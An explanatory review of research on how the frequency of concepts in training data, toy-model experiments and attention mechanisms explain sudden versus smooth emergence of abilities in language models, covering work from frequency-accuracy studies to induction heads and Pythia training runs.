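
The early evidence on language models concerns arithmetic. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often numbers occur in the Pile, a large public collection of text, and tested three models trained on it. With two solved examples in the prompt, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J got 36% of multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most frequent 10% than when it was among the least frequent 10%. On addition problems, it was 88% accurate overall and the gap was 17 points.

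The multiplication gap hardly changed, at 79 points, when frequency was measured by how often both numbers occurred near each other. It rose to 90 points when frequency was measured by how often the first number occurred near the correct answer. This may mean that GPT-J had partly memorised multiplication tables. A general shortage of examples is a less likely explanation, because even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times.

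However, many frequent numbers are small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. Difficulty probably accounts for some of the gap, though GPT-J's accuracy also differed by more than 20 points between problems with 24 and problems with 23. Razeghi and colleagues measured only correlations, so they couldn't separate the effects of frequency and difficulty.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, went further towards identifying a cause. For trivia questions such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% for questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% for those with about 10,000. That is roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold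 increase in documents, as in the invented example above.

A model can't work out a fact of this kind from the things it pairs. Text about Dante and separate text about Florence won't reveal that he was born there, however much of it the model sees. The trivia results are therefore evidence about the critical frequency, but they don't show how much training a model needs to combine concepts.

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether rare questions were simply harder by looking at the accuracy of people who had the relevant text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, the opposite of the models. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full dataset and once without the documents they had counted as relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on the questions that had originally had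 many.

The retraining is good evidence that the documents caused the model's knowledge. But it compares training on all the documents with training on none, so it can't show whether accuracy would rise gradually or jump as documents were added back. The models are also old. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model retrieved documents made it less dependent on how often a fact appeared in its training data.

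*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) later examined the effect inside models, using relations such as that between countries and their capitals. A model represents a relation linearly if one fixed linear transformation approximately turns its representation of any country into that of the country's capital. The researchers reconstructed the training batches of two OLMo models and counted how often the two sides of each relation occurred together. Once the average count passed a threshold, a good linear representation was very likely, even early in training. The analysis separates the number of examples from the length of training, which normally increase together, but the researchers only observed the counts and didn't change them.

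### Training language models with different frequencies

Controlled training can settle questions that correlations leave open. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. The models had to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". Since all the biographies had the same format and frequency, they should have been about equally hard to learn.

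The models learned little from the biographies until these passed a threshold share of the training text. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the text, but reached 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. A 70-million-parameter model trained on a smaller set of biographies stayed near zero up to 25% and improved steadily above 30%. More training didn't remove the threshold. At a 20% share, the smaller model's accuracy was still near zero after it had processed each biography about 3,000 times. The thresholds also appeared in the loss, a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain them.

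Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by competition for a model's limited capacity. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A/M^α, like the scaling laws for model size. Using one more unit of capacity for web text then lowers the loss by about αA/M^(α+1). Using that unit to store a fact lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the fact's frequency, f. The fact is worth storing only if it saves more than the web text does, so the threshold frequency follows

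f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

As the model grows, the benefit of spending more capacity on web text declines, and rarer facts become worth storing.

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues trained models on 10,000 biographies with widely different frequencies. They fitted α to the loss on web text and obtained 0.283, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283. The exponent they measured from the biographies was 1.152. For a model ten times larger, the predicted exponent implies a threshold about 19 times lower, and the measured exponent implies one about 14 times lower. This is a good match for such a simple theory. Because the threshold falls as models grow, developers who use a small model to decide how much harmful material they can safely leave in a dataset could leave far too much for a larger model.

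In the clearest intervention, Gu and colleagues removed some of a set of 1.28 million biographies but held the set's share of the training text fixed, so each remaining biography occurred more often. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies, each occurred 1.6 times as often as before, but the model still learned almost nothing. When they kept 56.25%, each occurred about 1.8 times as often, and accuracy over the original set rose to 40%. This small increase in frequency took the model from learning very few of the biographies to learning most of those that remained.

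The experiments cover one simple skill as well as facts. Gu and colleagues replaced every document containing the word "slope" in a mathematics dataset with generated examples of finding the slope between two points. Accuracy again rose suddenly as the dataset's share of the training text or the size of the model increased. Finding a slope combines subtraction and division, but the experiment changed the frequency of the whole task. Okawa and colleagues instead changed the frequency of a component, using colour and shape, and then tested new combinations. There is therefore causal evidence for a critical frequency in language models trained partly on synthetic text, but no equivalent test of how the frequency of component skills affects new combinations.

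Evidence from ordinary pretrained models is weaker. Gu and colleagues tested the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on Wikidata facts, using Wikipedia page views as a rough substitute for frequency in the training data. For each model, they found the lowest popularity above which it answered 60% of questions correctly. That popularity generally fell as models grew, in line with the formula, although the rate differed between families. But accuracy can also reach 60% by rising gradually, so this result supports the effect of model size without showing that individual facts have thresholds.

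### Whether many thresholds can produce a smooth curve

A log-linear average and a threshold for every concept are compatible. Suppose a model either knows a concept fully or doesn't know it at all, and each concept has its own threshold. Average accuracy at frequency f is then the share of concepts whose thresholds are below f. If the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10 and 1,000,000 examples, the average is

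accuracy = (log₁₀ f − 1) / 5

for frequencies in that range. Accuracy is 20% at 100 examples, 40% at 1,000 and 60% at 10,000, which is exactly log-linear even though no concept improves gradually. If the thresholds bunch together in the middle of the range, the average follows an S-shape, and its central part can still look straight.

Thresholds probably vary between concepts. In the toy model, colour needed fewer examples than shape, and in Stable Diffusion the estimated threshold was lower for politicians than for celebrities, perhaps because more of the politicians' pictures showed one person alone. Gu and colleagues expect such variation to make sharp transitions less visible in real datasets, since an encyclopedia contains both simple facts and complicated theories. Udandarao and colleagues, like Kandpal and colleagues, averaged over many concepts or questions of similar frequency, which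 would hide any individual jumps. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, argues more generally that current evaluation practices obscure how models perform on rare knowledge.

Researchers could look for individual thresholds in existing models by plotting each concept's accuracy separately. In the example, if each concept had its own threshold, 40% of the concepts with 1,000 examples would be at full accuracy and the other 60% at zero. If models learned concepts gradually, most of these concepts would be at intermediate levels, although differences in difficulty would spread them out. Each concept would need many test questions or a continuous score, because a single question marked right or wrong makes every result look all-or-nothing.

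Retraining with different numbers of examples would be more decisive but expensive. Verma and colleagues estimate that finding the threshold for one concept with 100,000 pictures would cost about $10 million for an image generator like Stable Diffusion. Smaller models would be cheaper, and one run could vary the number of examples for many unrelated concepts. If thresholds produced the log-linear curve in the example, raising every concept from 1,000 examples to 10,000 would take a fifth of them from zero to full accuracy and leave the rest unchanged. If learning were gradual, most concepts would improve by about 20 points.

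## Whether overlapping skills in natural text explain smooth scaling curves

If each concept has its own threshold, average performance across many concepts can still rise smoothly. This may explain why the average loss of large language models falls smoothly even though toy networks acquire composite abilities in jumps. Either large models also learn in jumps and averaging hides them, or the jumps depend on features of toy data that natural text lacks.

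### The quantization model

The best-known case for hidden jumps comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, or quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact, or a basic skill such as continuing a sequence of numbers. A well-trained model learns the most widely used quanta first, and their frequencies of use follow a power law. The k-th most used skill helps with a share of predictions

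p_k ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

where α is a positive constant.

In the simplest version, each prediction needs only one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on the prediction by a fixed amount. The excess loss is then proportional to the share of predictions that need a skill the model hasn't learned. After a model has learned n skills, that share is roughly proportional to 1/n^α.

Suppose α is 1, so that frequencies are proportional to 1/k²:

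| Skills learned | Predictions that need an unlearned skill | Predictions that the next skill would fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 15% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.00006% |

Each new skill lowers the loss in a single step, but only the first few steps are large enough to see. The 11th skill removes about 9% of the remaining excess loss, the 101st about 1% and the 1,001st about 0.1%.

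To derive a scaling law from skills, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. A model with ten times as many parameters then holds ten times as many skills, and its excess loss falls as 1/N^α. They also assume that a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn each skill. If the thousandth skill is 100 times rarer than the hundredth, learning ten times as many skills takes 100 times as much data. In general, excess loss falls with data as 1/D^(α/(α+1)).

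The theory therefore links the exponents for parameters and data. In the scaling law that Arora and Goyal used, the parameter exponent is 0.34, for which the theory implies a data exponent of 0.25. The fitted value is 0.28, which is fairly close, but a single pair of exponents is little evidence.

### Smooth averages in toy data

Michaud and colleagues then built a dataset that meets these assumptions. Each input is a string of ones and zeros. The first 500 positions indicate which of 500 subtasks applies, and the remaining 100 contain random bits. For each subtask, the network has to discover which three positions matter and decide whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. With α set to 0.4, the most common subtask occurred about 25 times as often as the tenth most common.

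They trained small networks of different widths on datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. The average loss fell roughly along the predicted curves as training time, network size or the amount of data increased. Individual subtasks, however, showed emergence whichever of the three increased, with the loss staying flat and then dropping. The networks learned the common subtasks first.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, a follow-up from September 2026, measures the smoothing in a similar experiment with 64 subtasks. The average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on the median subtask.

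These experiments show that discrete skills can produce a smooth curve. The researchers built the required structure into the data, so the experiments can't show that natural text works the same way.

### Other ways to get a smooth curve

Each skill still emerges abruptly when a curve averages over separate skills, so testing the right skill at the right time would still show a jump. Two features of natural text could make even individual skills emerge gradually.

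Natural text could smooth scaling curves in two ways. First, a single prediction may need several skills. To continue a conversation between physicists, a model needs grammar, some physics and the ability to track who is speaking, and each skill may lower the loss a little when the model acquires it. Second, the same skill appears in many contexts, so a model may learn it early and get partial help from it on tasks that it can't yet do.

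The 500 subtasks exclude both. Each input needs one skill, and knowing which positions count in one subtask reveals nothing about any other.

Michaud and colleagues looked for evidence of separate skills in seven Pythia models, which have 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. They measured each model's loss on about 10 million individual tokens of test text. On some tokens, the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but more typically it improved gradually over several sizes. They call these patterns "monogenic" and "polygenic", by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or on many.

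On this account, performance on a benchmark task improves abruptly if the task needs only one skill, or several that the model learns at about the same time, and gradually if the model learns the skills at very different times.

The tokens whose loss falls gradually support the idea that predictions need several skills, but only if skills are discrete. A model with no discrete skills would also improve gradually. Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption, and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. The tokens whose loss falls abruptly don't prove that skills are discrete either, because the comparison included only one training run at each size, and among 10 million tokens, some would show a sharp drop by chance.

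### Looking for the skills inside a model

Michaud and colleagues also tried to identify the skills by comparing gradients. The gradient for a prediction measures how a small change to each parameter would alter the loss. If a model uses the same internal mechanisms for two predictions, their gradients should be similar.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 tokens to which the smallest Pythia model gave a probability above about 90%, and grouped those with similar gradients. Many clusters made sense. In one, the model was continuing numerical sequences, though the correct token varied. Most clusters involved a single token, usually predicted for the same reason each time, but some clusters had no clear theme.

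If each cluster corresponds to a skill, cluster sizes should follow the power law. Michaud and colleagues found that the average loss of the six smaller Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083. They left out the largest model because it didn't fit the trend. Cluster size should then fall with rank k as 1/k^1.08, which is a slope of −1.08 on a log-log plot. Between the 100th and 1,000th clusters, the researchers measured a slope of about −1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the prediction.

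It would also be compatible with quite different predictions. The theory describes loss above a floor. Arora and Goyal used a scaling law that includes a floor and has an exponent of 0.34, which implies a slope of −1.34, slightly closer to the measured value. The sample is also limited to predictions that a very small model already gets right, so it can't show how often text requires the rarer skills that larger models learn.

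Taken literally, an exponent of 0.083 means that there are a very large number of skills. The most used one would help with only 8% of predictions, and a model with a thousand skills would still have 54% of its excess loss, compared with 0.06% in the example above. If so, we shouldn't expect individual steps to show in the average.

### The objection that toy data lacks redundancy and overlap

Toy data often presents each piece of information in only one way. In 2023, when a toy result seemed to contradict the known abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Allen-Zhu and Li wrote that internet data, by contrast, "presents information variably, often repeating it with diverse wordings and orderings".

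Toy data also tends to keep skills separate. Michaud and colleagues modelled quanta as independent, but acknowledge that a hierarchy in which some skills depend on others may make more sense. Liu and colleagues likewise criticise the hypothesis for typically treating skills as separate contributions that add up.

In natural text, a skill such as understanding "because" is useful in news, recipes and physics alike, and most passages require many skills at once, as in Arora and Goyal's graph. A model trained on such text therefore gets frequent training in the component skills of a rare task, even if it seldom sees the task itself. Sudden jumps in toy models may occur only because toy data doesn't provide this training, which is a serious objection to assuming that toy findings transfer to large language models.

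However, redundancy and overlap are properties of the data, so an experimenter can add them to a toy model and see what changes.

### Adding redundancy to invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li did this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences and gave the same kinds of facts as the biographies Gu and colleagues later used, plus the person's place of work. They trained a 124-million-parameter network on the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then tested it on questions about the other half.

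With one biography per person, the network memorised the text almost perfectly but could rarely answer questions about it. Varied repetition changed this:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences shuffled | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

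More training on the single biographies didn't help. A network of 682 million parameters still failed after seeing each person's biography 1,350 times.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the network's internal activity. When the network had trained on one biography per person, the classifiers could identify the employer only 2% of the time until the network reached the words just before the employer's name. The network had apparently learned to infer the employer from the whole preceding text rather than from the person's name. When it had trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could identify nearly every fact from the first position tested, before the biography had stated any of them.

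They also tested a form of overlap by adding 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, while leaving the original people's biographies unchanged. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. In a more realistic version, with biographies written by a language model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Training on the celebrities had changed how the network stored facts about the original people. Replacing the celebrity biographies with text from Wikipedia and books didn't produce the same benefit, so the added text had to be similar to the original biographies.

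So the objection is right that redundancy can completely change a toy result. Someone who had seen only the single-biography experiment might have concluded that language models can't learn to answer questions from ordinary text. But Allen-Zhu and Li compared accuracy at the end of training, so we can't tell from their results whether redundancy makes an ability appear more gradually.

### Repetition and the timing of jumps

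Attention, which moves information between tokens, is sparse when nearly all its weight falls on a few of them. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that finding the right tokens can take a long time, because attention usually starts out spread evenly. If only one token in a sequence of 500 matters, it initially gets 1/500 of the weight.

Their simplest toy model has to find the one relevant token in a sequence and transform it in a fixed way. At first, the relevant token has too little influence for the network to learn the transformation quickly. Until the network has partly learned the transformation, attending more to that token also does little to reduce the loss. Progress on each eventually speeds up the other, so the loss stays nearly flat and then falls abruptly.

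If the sequence has T tokens, each token consists of d numbers, and the relevant token appears B times, the length of the flat stretch is roughly proportional to

T√d / B

Doubling the length of the sequence doubles the wait, and showing the relevant token twice halves it. Repeating the same token across many training sequences also helps. If a fixed token fills the relevant position with probability p, the expression becomes

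T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64 and p = 0.5, the wait is about a quarter as long as without repetition. The network first learns to transform the repeated token. This draws its attention to the right position, which helps it learn to transform other tokens. Learning one case therefore partly helps the network learn the rest, as the overlap account requires.

Zucchet and colleagues then trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a more realistic task. The network read a list of paired symbols, followed by one symbol from the list, and had to output its partner. Repetition within a sequence made this ability appear up to about four times sooner, and repetition across sequences about twice as soon, even when the test data contained no repetition. Too much repetition led the networks to learn shortcuts, such as choosing the symbol that occurred most often.

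In these experiments, repetition mainly made the jump happen earlier, so redundancy doesn't necessarily make learning gradual. But if different skills benefit from different amounts of repetition, it could spread their jumps over a longer period and smooth the average. The toy theory does not test that possibility.

Zucchet and colleagues are cautious about extending their explanation to large models, because most reports of emergence in those models plot performance against training computation, which combines model size and training time.

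### Splitting the loss into examples and directions

A more direct test for hidden jumps is to split up the loss of a model trained on ordinary text. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split it by example and by direction of change in the model's weights. Splitting by example alone isn't enough if an example needs several skills, because learning one of them may barely affect the example's total loss.

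Training moves all of a model's weights at once, and any such movement can be broken down into movements along separate directions. The change in loss on an example x is then approximately

change in loss on x ≈ Σ (slope of x's loss along direction b) × (distance moved along b)

where the sum runs over the chosen directions. If the slope is −2 and the weights move 0.1 along that direction, the direction gets credit for a fall of 0.2. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for curvature. They chose directions along which the average loss curved most sharply, tracked each example's loss along each one, and grouped examples whose curves had similar shapes.

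The method was first tested on a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the answer digits by their ordinary loss curves largely sorted them by position, and digits that required a carry made up at most 51% of any group. When the loss was split by direction, they made up 97% of the best group. Along that direction, the model's improvement on carries appeared as a distinct change that the ordinary loss curves mostly obscured.

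They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. The method found groups of predictions that shared a grammatical pattern, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of these groups improved suddenly along one direction while their ordinary loss fell smoothly.

Another case involved noun phrases that rename something just mentioned and similar-looking phrases that don't, such as items in a list. When the loss fell for one group, it tended to rise for the other, although the falls were generally larger. This is a sign of overlap in real text, but it also shows that a change that helps with one construction can hurt with another.

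This is the strongest evidence so far that natural text produces hidden jumps, but a jump along one direction doesn't amount to a sudden gain in ability. Movement along other directions can offset it, so the model's behavior may never change suddenly. The method is also selective. In the Wikipedia experiment, it discarded on average more than half of the tokens for each direction because their loss rose along that direction.

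Kangaslahti and colleagues also report that 36% of the groups in the addition experiment have a "hidden breakthrough" after the average loss levels off. Their formula takes the point of greatest acceleration in each curve as the start of a breakthrough. Even a gradual curve has such a point, so the count is better evidence of when the changes happened than of how abrupt they were. The method requires frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and the team hasn't applied it to larger models.

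### When skills depend on one another

The 2026 follow-up keeps the idea of discrete skills but drops the assumption that they are independent. It estimates the time that a network needs to learn a skill q as

time to learn q ∝ κ_q / p_q

Here p_q is the share of examples that need the skill, and κ_q is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network already knows. Learning one skill can therefore make another easier to learn. A network that can square numbers can learn to compute eighth powers by squaring three times, which may be much easier than learning them from scratch.

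The researchers tested this with 32 tasks that each combined a private part with a part shared across tasks. Each part was a one or a zero, and the answer was zero only when both parts were ones. A network that can compute neither part can learn only that the answer is usually one, which leaves a loss of 0.81 bits. If it can compute one part, the answer is certain half of the time and equally likely to be one or zero otherwise, so the loss falls to 0.5 bits. Once it can compute both, the loss is zero. In the example the researchers highlight, the loss levelled off near 0.5 before falling again.

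The way the parts combine determines whether such a pause is possible. If the answer were one only when the two parts differed, knowing one part would leave both answers equally likely, and the loss would fall in a single jump when the network learned the other part. Natural tasks could be of either kind, so overlap alone doesn't guarantee gradual improvement. In the highlighted example, the network also learned the shared part last, even though it was useful in many tasks.

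Changing how often tasks appear in the data can reverse the order in which a network learns them. In a separate experiment, some tasks built on the answers to simpler ones. The network learned the simpler tasks first when the two kinds were about equally common, but it learned most of the complex tasks first when those were five times as common, apparently by computing their answers directly. This toy-model result is causal evidence that frequency can override the order Liu and colleagues observed in language models, where the parts of a task were learned before the whole.

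Dependencies between skills can also produce a scaling law. Basic skills are few and widely used, while the specialised skills that build on them are many but rarely used. If rarity and number grow at the right relative rates, the frequencies follow the same power law that Michaud and colleagues assumed. In toy networks, the fitted exponents for network size were within 6% of the predictions. The exponents for data were off by 10% to 27% and depended on which part of the curve the researchers fitted. But the researchers chose the balance between rarity and depth, so these results don't show that natural text has it.

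Their experiment closest to language used a small Transformer that learned to write numbers as English words, for example turning 346 into "three hundred forty six". They extracted 13 candidate skills from its training history and built a simpler model out of them. The simpler model's most likely next token matched the original's 84.7% of the time. Most of the 13 skills developed in separate bursts, even though the method didn't require sudden growth.

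Number names follow a short set of known rules, which makes the extracted skills easy to recognise. The researchers say they have not yet tested the approach on natural language or large models, where complex skills may develop gradually. They would also need to check whether the same skills reappear when they retrain the network.

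## Whether single capabilities appear suddenly and at random during training

Toy models suggest two explanations for why a single capability appears at a particular moment in training. One is that it appears once the network has seen enough of the right data, in which case it should appear at about the same time in runs that differ only in their random seed. The other is that the network has to find the right way to direct its attention by chance, in which case the time should vary between runs. Small language models show both patterns to some degree.

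### A toy language with classes of things

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) give the best-developed version of the data explanation in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. They trained a two-layer Transformer on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words go together, much as in English a man can be tall and can walk, but a telephone can't walk. The language had 900 entities (the equivalents of men and telephones) and 18,000 descriptive properties, divided equally among 10 classes. An entity could take only properties of its own class, and the training sentences paired it with 15% of those.

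The network had to write sentences freely, put scrambled words in order, and write sentences containing given words. It learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps, its verb choices went from almost never valid to almost always valid, and its scores on unscrambling and on writing with given words rose soon afterwards.

The network took longer to learn descriptive properties. For a long stretch, it gave entities a valid property about 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. The share eventually rose to 30–35%. Lubana and colleagues estimate that memorising the pairs seen so far would have yielded at most 20%, so the network must have inferred which entities and properties belong together.

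They propose a stricter definition of emergence on this basis, in which performance must jump on several tasks together, and the jump must coincide with the network learning a general regularity in the data. The verb phase fits this definition well. The property phase fits less well, because accuracy started to rise suddenly but then grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training steps.

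### When scattered links join up

To explain the delay, Lubana and colleagues draw a graph with entities on one side and properties on the other, and link an entity to a property when a training sentence pairs them. If the network has read that women eat, that students eat and that students jump, a path leads from "woman" to "jump" through "eat" and "student", even though no sentence has paired "woman" with "jump".

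Early in training, the links form many small clusters, and few such paths exist. Percolation theory, which studies how networks become connected, shows that a giant cluster starts to form at a specific number of links. Lubana and colleagues suggest that this is when the model begins to generalise to pairs it has never seen.

The threshold follows from a short calculation. Let there be E entities and K properties, and let each possible link exist with probability p. An entity then has pK links on average, and a property has pE. Starting from one entity, crossing to its properties and returning to other entities reaches about

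pK × pE = p²EK

new entities. If this number is below 1, each round trip reaches fewer entities than the last and the path dies out. If it is above 1, the path keeps spreading. The threshold is therefore p = 1/√(EK), and since there are EK possible links, the number of links at the threshold is

p × EK = √(EK)

With 1,000 entities and 4,000 properties, a giant cluster forms when about 2,000 of the 4 million possible links have been added at random. Each entity then has two links on average and each property has half a link, so following links from an entity to its properties and back leads to one new entity on average. Just past this threshold, the cluster grows in proportion to the number of extra links. The theory therefore predicts a bend in the curve, as in the property phase, rather than a vertical jump.

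### How far the onset moved

If the number of entities stays fixed, the onset should be proportional to the square root of the number of properties. Lubana and colleagues varied that number from 14,800 to 38,800, a factor of 2.6, which should delay the onset by a factor of 1.6. They then looked for the exponent a that made the curves line up when onset was taken as proportional to K^a. The preprint version, *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), gives these exponents, where theory predicts 0.5:

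| Task and measure | 900 entities, 10 classes | 1,800 entities, 10 classes | 900 entities, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing: share of valid descriptions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unscrambling: rank of valid properties among next words | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unscrambling: accuracy | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Unscrambling: log-probability of the correct sentence | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Free writing matches the theory, but accuracy at unscrambling does not. Its exponent of 1.5 means the onset came 4.2 times later over the sweep, rather than the 1.6 times the theory predicts. A second method, which fitted two straight lines to each curve and located the bend, gave an exponent of 1.4. Lubana and colleagues expect learning to unscramble to add its own delay, but they do not explain why the exponent is higher.

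Even the exponent of 0.5 is a loose measurement, because the sweep was narrow. For one measure of free writing, the curves lined up reasonably well with any exponent from 0.5 to 1, and only a second way of plotting them favoured 0.5. All the exponents concern the number of properties, so they don't test the prediction that doubling the number of entities alone should delay the onset by a factor of 1.4.

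The theory also predicts shifts in the onset much better than it predicts the onset's timing. With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the predicted threshold is about 4,000 links. The network trained on 128 sentences per step, about a quarter of which described a property, so it had seen that many links within roughly 130 steps. Its descriptions began to improve only between 1,000 and 7,000 steps, depending on the number of properties.

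If the network had to see a pair several times before the link counted, the law would change, because repeats of the same pair become rarer as the number of possible pairs grows. If each pair had to occur twice, the exponent would be 0.75.

Lubana and colleagues leave tests on language models such as Pythia to future work. A proper test of the square-root law would need a set of concepts whose pairings researchers could count in the training text, and several models trained on texts with different numbers of those concepts. The Pythia studies described below measure when abilities appear but don't vary the number of concepts, so they can neither support nor refute the law.

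### Induction heads

Researchers have had more success following a specific mechanism from small networks to larger ones. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue repeated text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it attends to the word that followed the earlier "cat" and makes "sat" more probable. The induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, which gives each token information about the token before it.

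*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 Transformers through training. Every model with more than one layer went through a short early phase in which induction heads formed and the model became much better at using earlier text. The paper measured this ability by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The training loss also had a small bump during this phase.

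When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the improvement in the models' ability to use earlier text shifted to the same time. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced this ability. For large models, however, their evidence was mainly correlational, and they presented the claim that induction heads account for most of this ability as a hypothesis.

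*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tried the same intervention on larger models. It disabled all the induction heads in pretrained models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, then tested how well the models predicted synthetic sequences of tokens. The two smaller models fell to chance. The largest did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little or no effect on any of the models.

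This is good evidence that the mechanism transfers, at least for such sequences. It doesn't show how suddenly the heads formed, because the models had already finished training.

### Ten runs of each Pythia model

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine more training runs for each of the five smallest Pythia models, which have 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The ten runs at each size differ in their starting weights and in the order of the training text.

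Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten runs at each of these sizes. They tested four abilities with one prompt each:

- repeating a string of tokens to its end;
- completing a word after seeing it earlier in the prompt;
- continuing a numbered list;
- naming the recipient in a sentence where John gives something to Mary.

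Baherwani and colleagues counted a run as having an ability if the correct token was its most probable next token at the final checkpoint. They used binary search over each run's checkpoints to find when the ability first appeared. This works only if a model never loses the ability after gaining it, which they checked. They placed the onset halfway between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it.

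All ten runs at 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to repeat the string, but some runs of smaller models never did. Successful runs of the same size learned it at quite different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average. Naming the recipient was harder, and most runs at around 124 million parameters could not do it.

Baherwani and colleagues plot one run for each task. In each of these runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then shot up between one checkpoint and the next. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump, because probability is a continuous score.

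The random onset is similar to what Okawa and colleagues assume in their formula, that a network has the same small chance of acquiring a missing skill at every step. If that chance is constant, the standard deviation of the onset times should be about as large as the average wait. Baherwani and colleagues plot the individual times but don't compare the two, and ten runs per size would allow only a rough comparison.

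They attribute the differences between runs to the starting weights. But the number and sizes of the runs suggest that they are the ones van der Wal and colleagues released. If so, the order of the training text also differed between runs, and either the weights or the order could have caused the differences.

### Putting later attention into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues then asked what changes inside a model when a capability first appears. An attention head's output is the product of two tables of numbers, S and V. S contains the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and V contains the information that the tokens supply. The researchers ran the prompt through the first successful checkpoint, copied S from one head, and put it into the same head of the preceding checkpoint, leaving the rest of that model unchanged.

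They did this for every head and ranked the heads by how much the swap raised the probability of the correct token. Swapping the attention weights of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the improvement, while swapping fewer recovered less. In the string-repetition task, one head had changed from nearly uniform attention to attending to the previous token, and another had begun to attend to the token the model should copy. These are the two roles that Olsson and colleagues described.

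This is good evidence of a shared cause, but the set-up favoured that result. Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery. They also chose tasks that depend mostly on attending to the right token. Once a head attends to "Mary", the model has little left to do except output the name.

The swap also went back only one checkpoint, so it shows that attention was what was missing at the end of the wait, when the rest of the model may already have been ready. A capability like multiplication, which requires calculation as well as finding the right digits, could have a different bottleneck.

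### What makes an attention pattern hard to find

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built toy tasks for which they knew it. In one, a network reads 16 random bits and must output 16 more. Each output is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. The network has to learn which three inputs determine each output.

The total loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped in steps. In the step the researchers examined closely, two heads had together found the inputs for a single output. Networks with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times, as the Pythia runs had done with string repetition.

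When the researchers pushed the network's attention towards the correct inputs from the start, it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. The odd-or-even calculation was therefore easy, and finding the inputs had taken nearly all the training time.

Sparsity here means the share of inputs that matter. With 8 inputs, networks could learn the task at any sparsity. With 16, they struggled most when about half of the inputs mattered. With 32, they almost always failed to learn it within 10,000 steps unless an output depended on a single input or on all of them. This may be because there are more possible sets of relevant inputs when about half of the inputs matter. There are 560 ways to choose 3 inputs from 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8, but only one way to choose all 16. With 32 inputs, there are about 600 million ways to choose half of them.

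A second task isolated the effect of context length. The network read successive rows of coloured cells, where each cell's next colour always depended on three cells: itself and its two neighbours. Longer rows made these three cells harder to find. As rows grew, the loss stayed flat for longer, and with 512 cells per row the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. Pushing attention towards the right cells cut the flat stretch to about 100 steps at every length.

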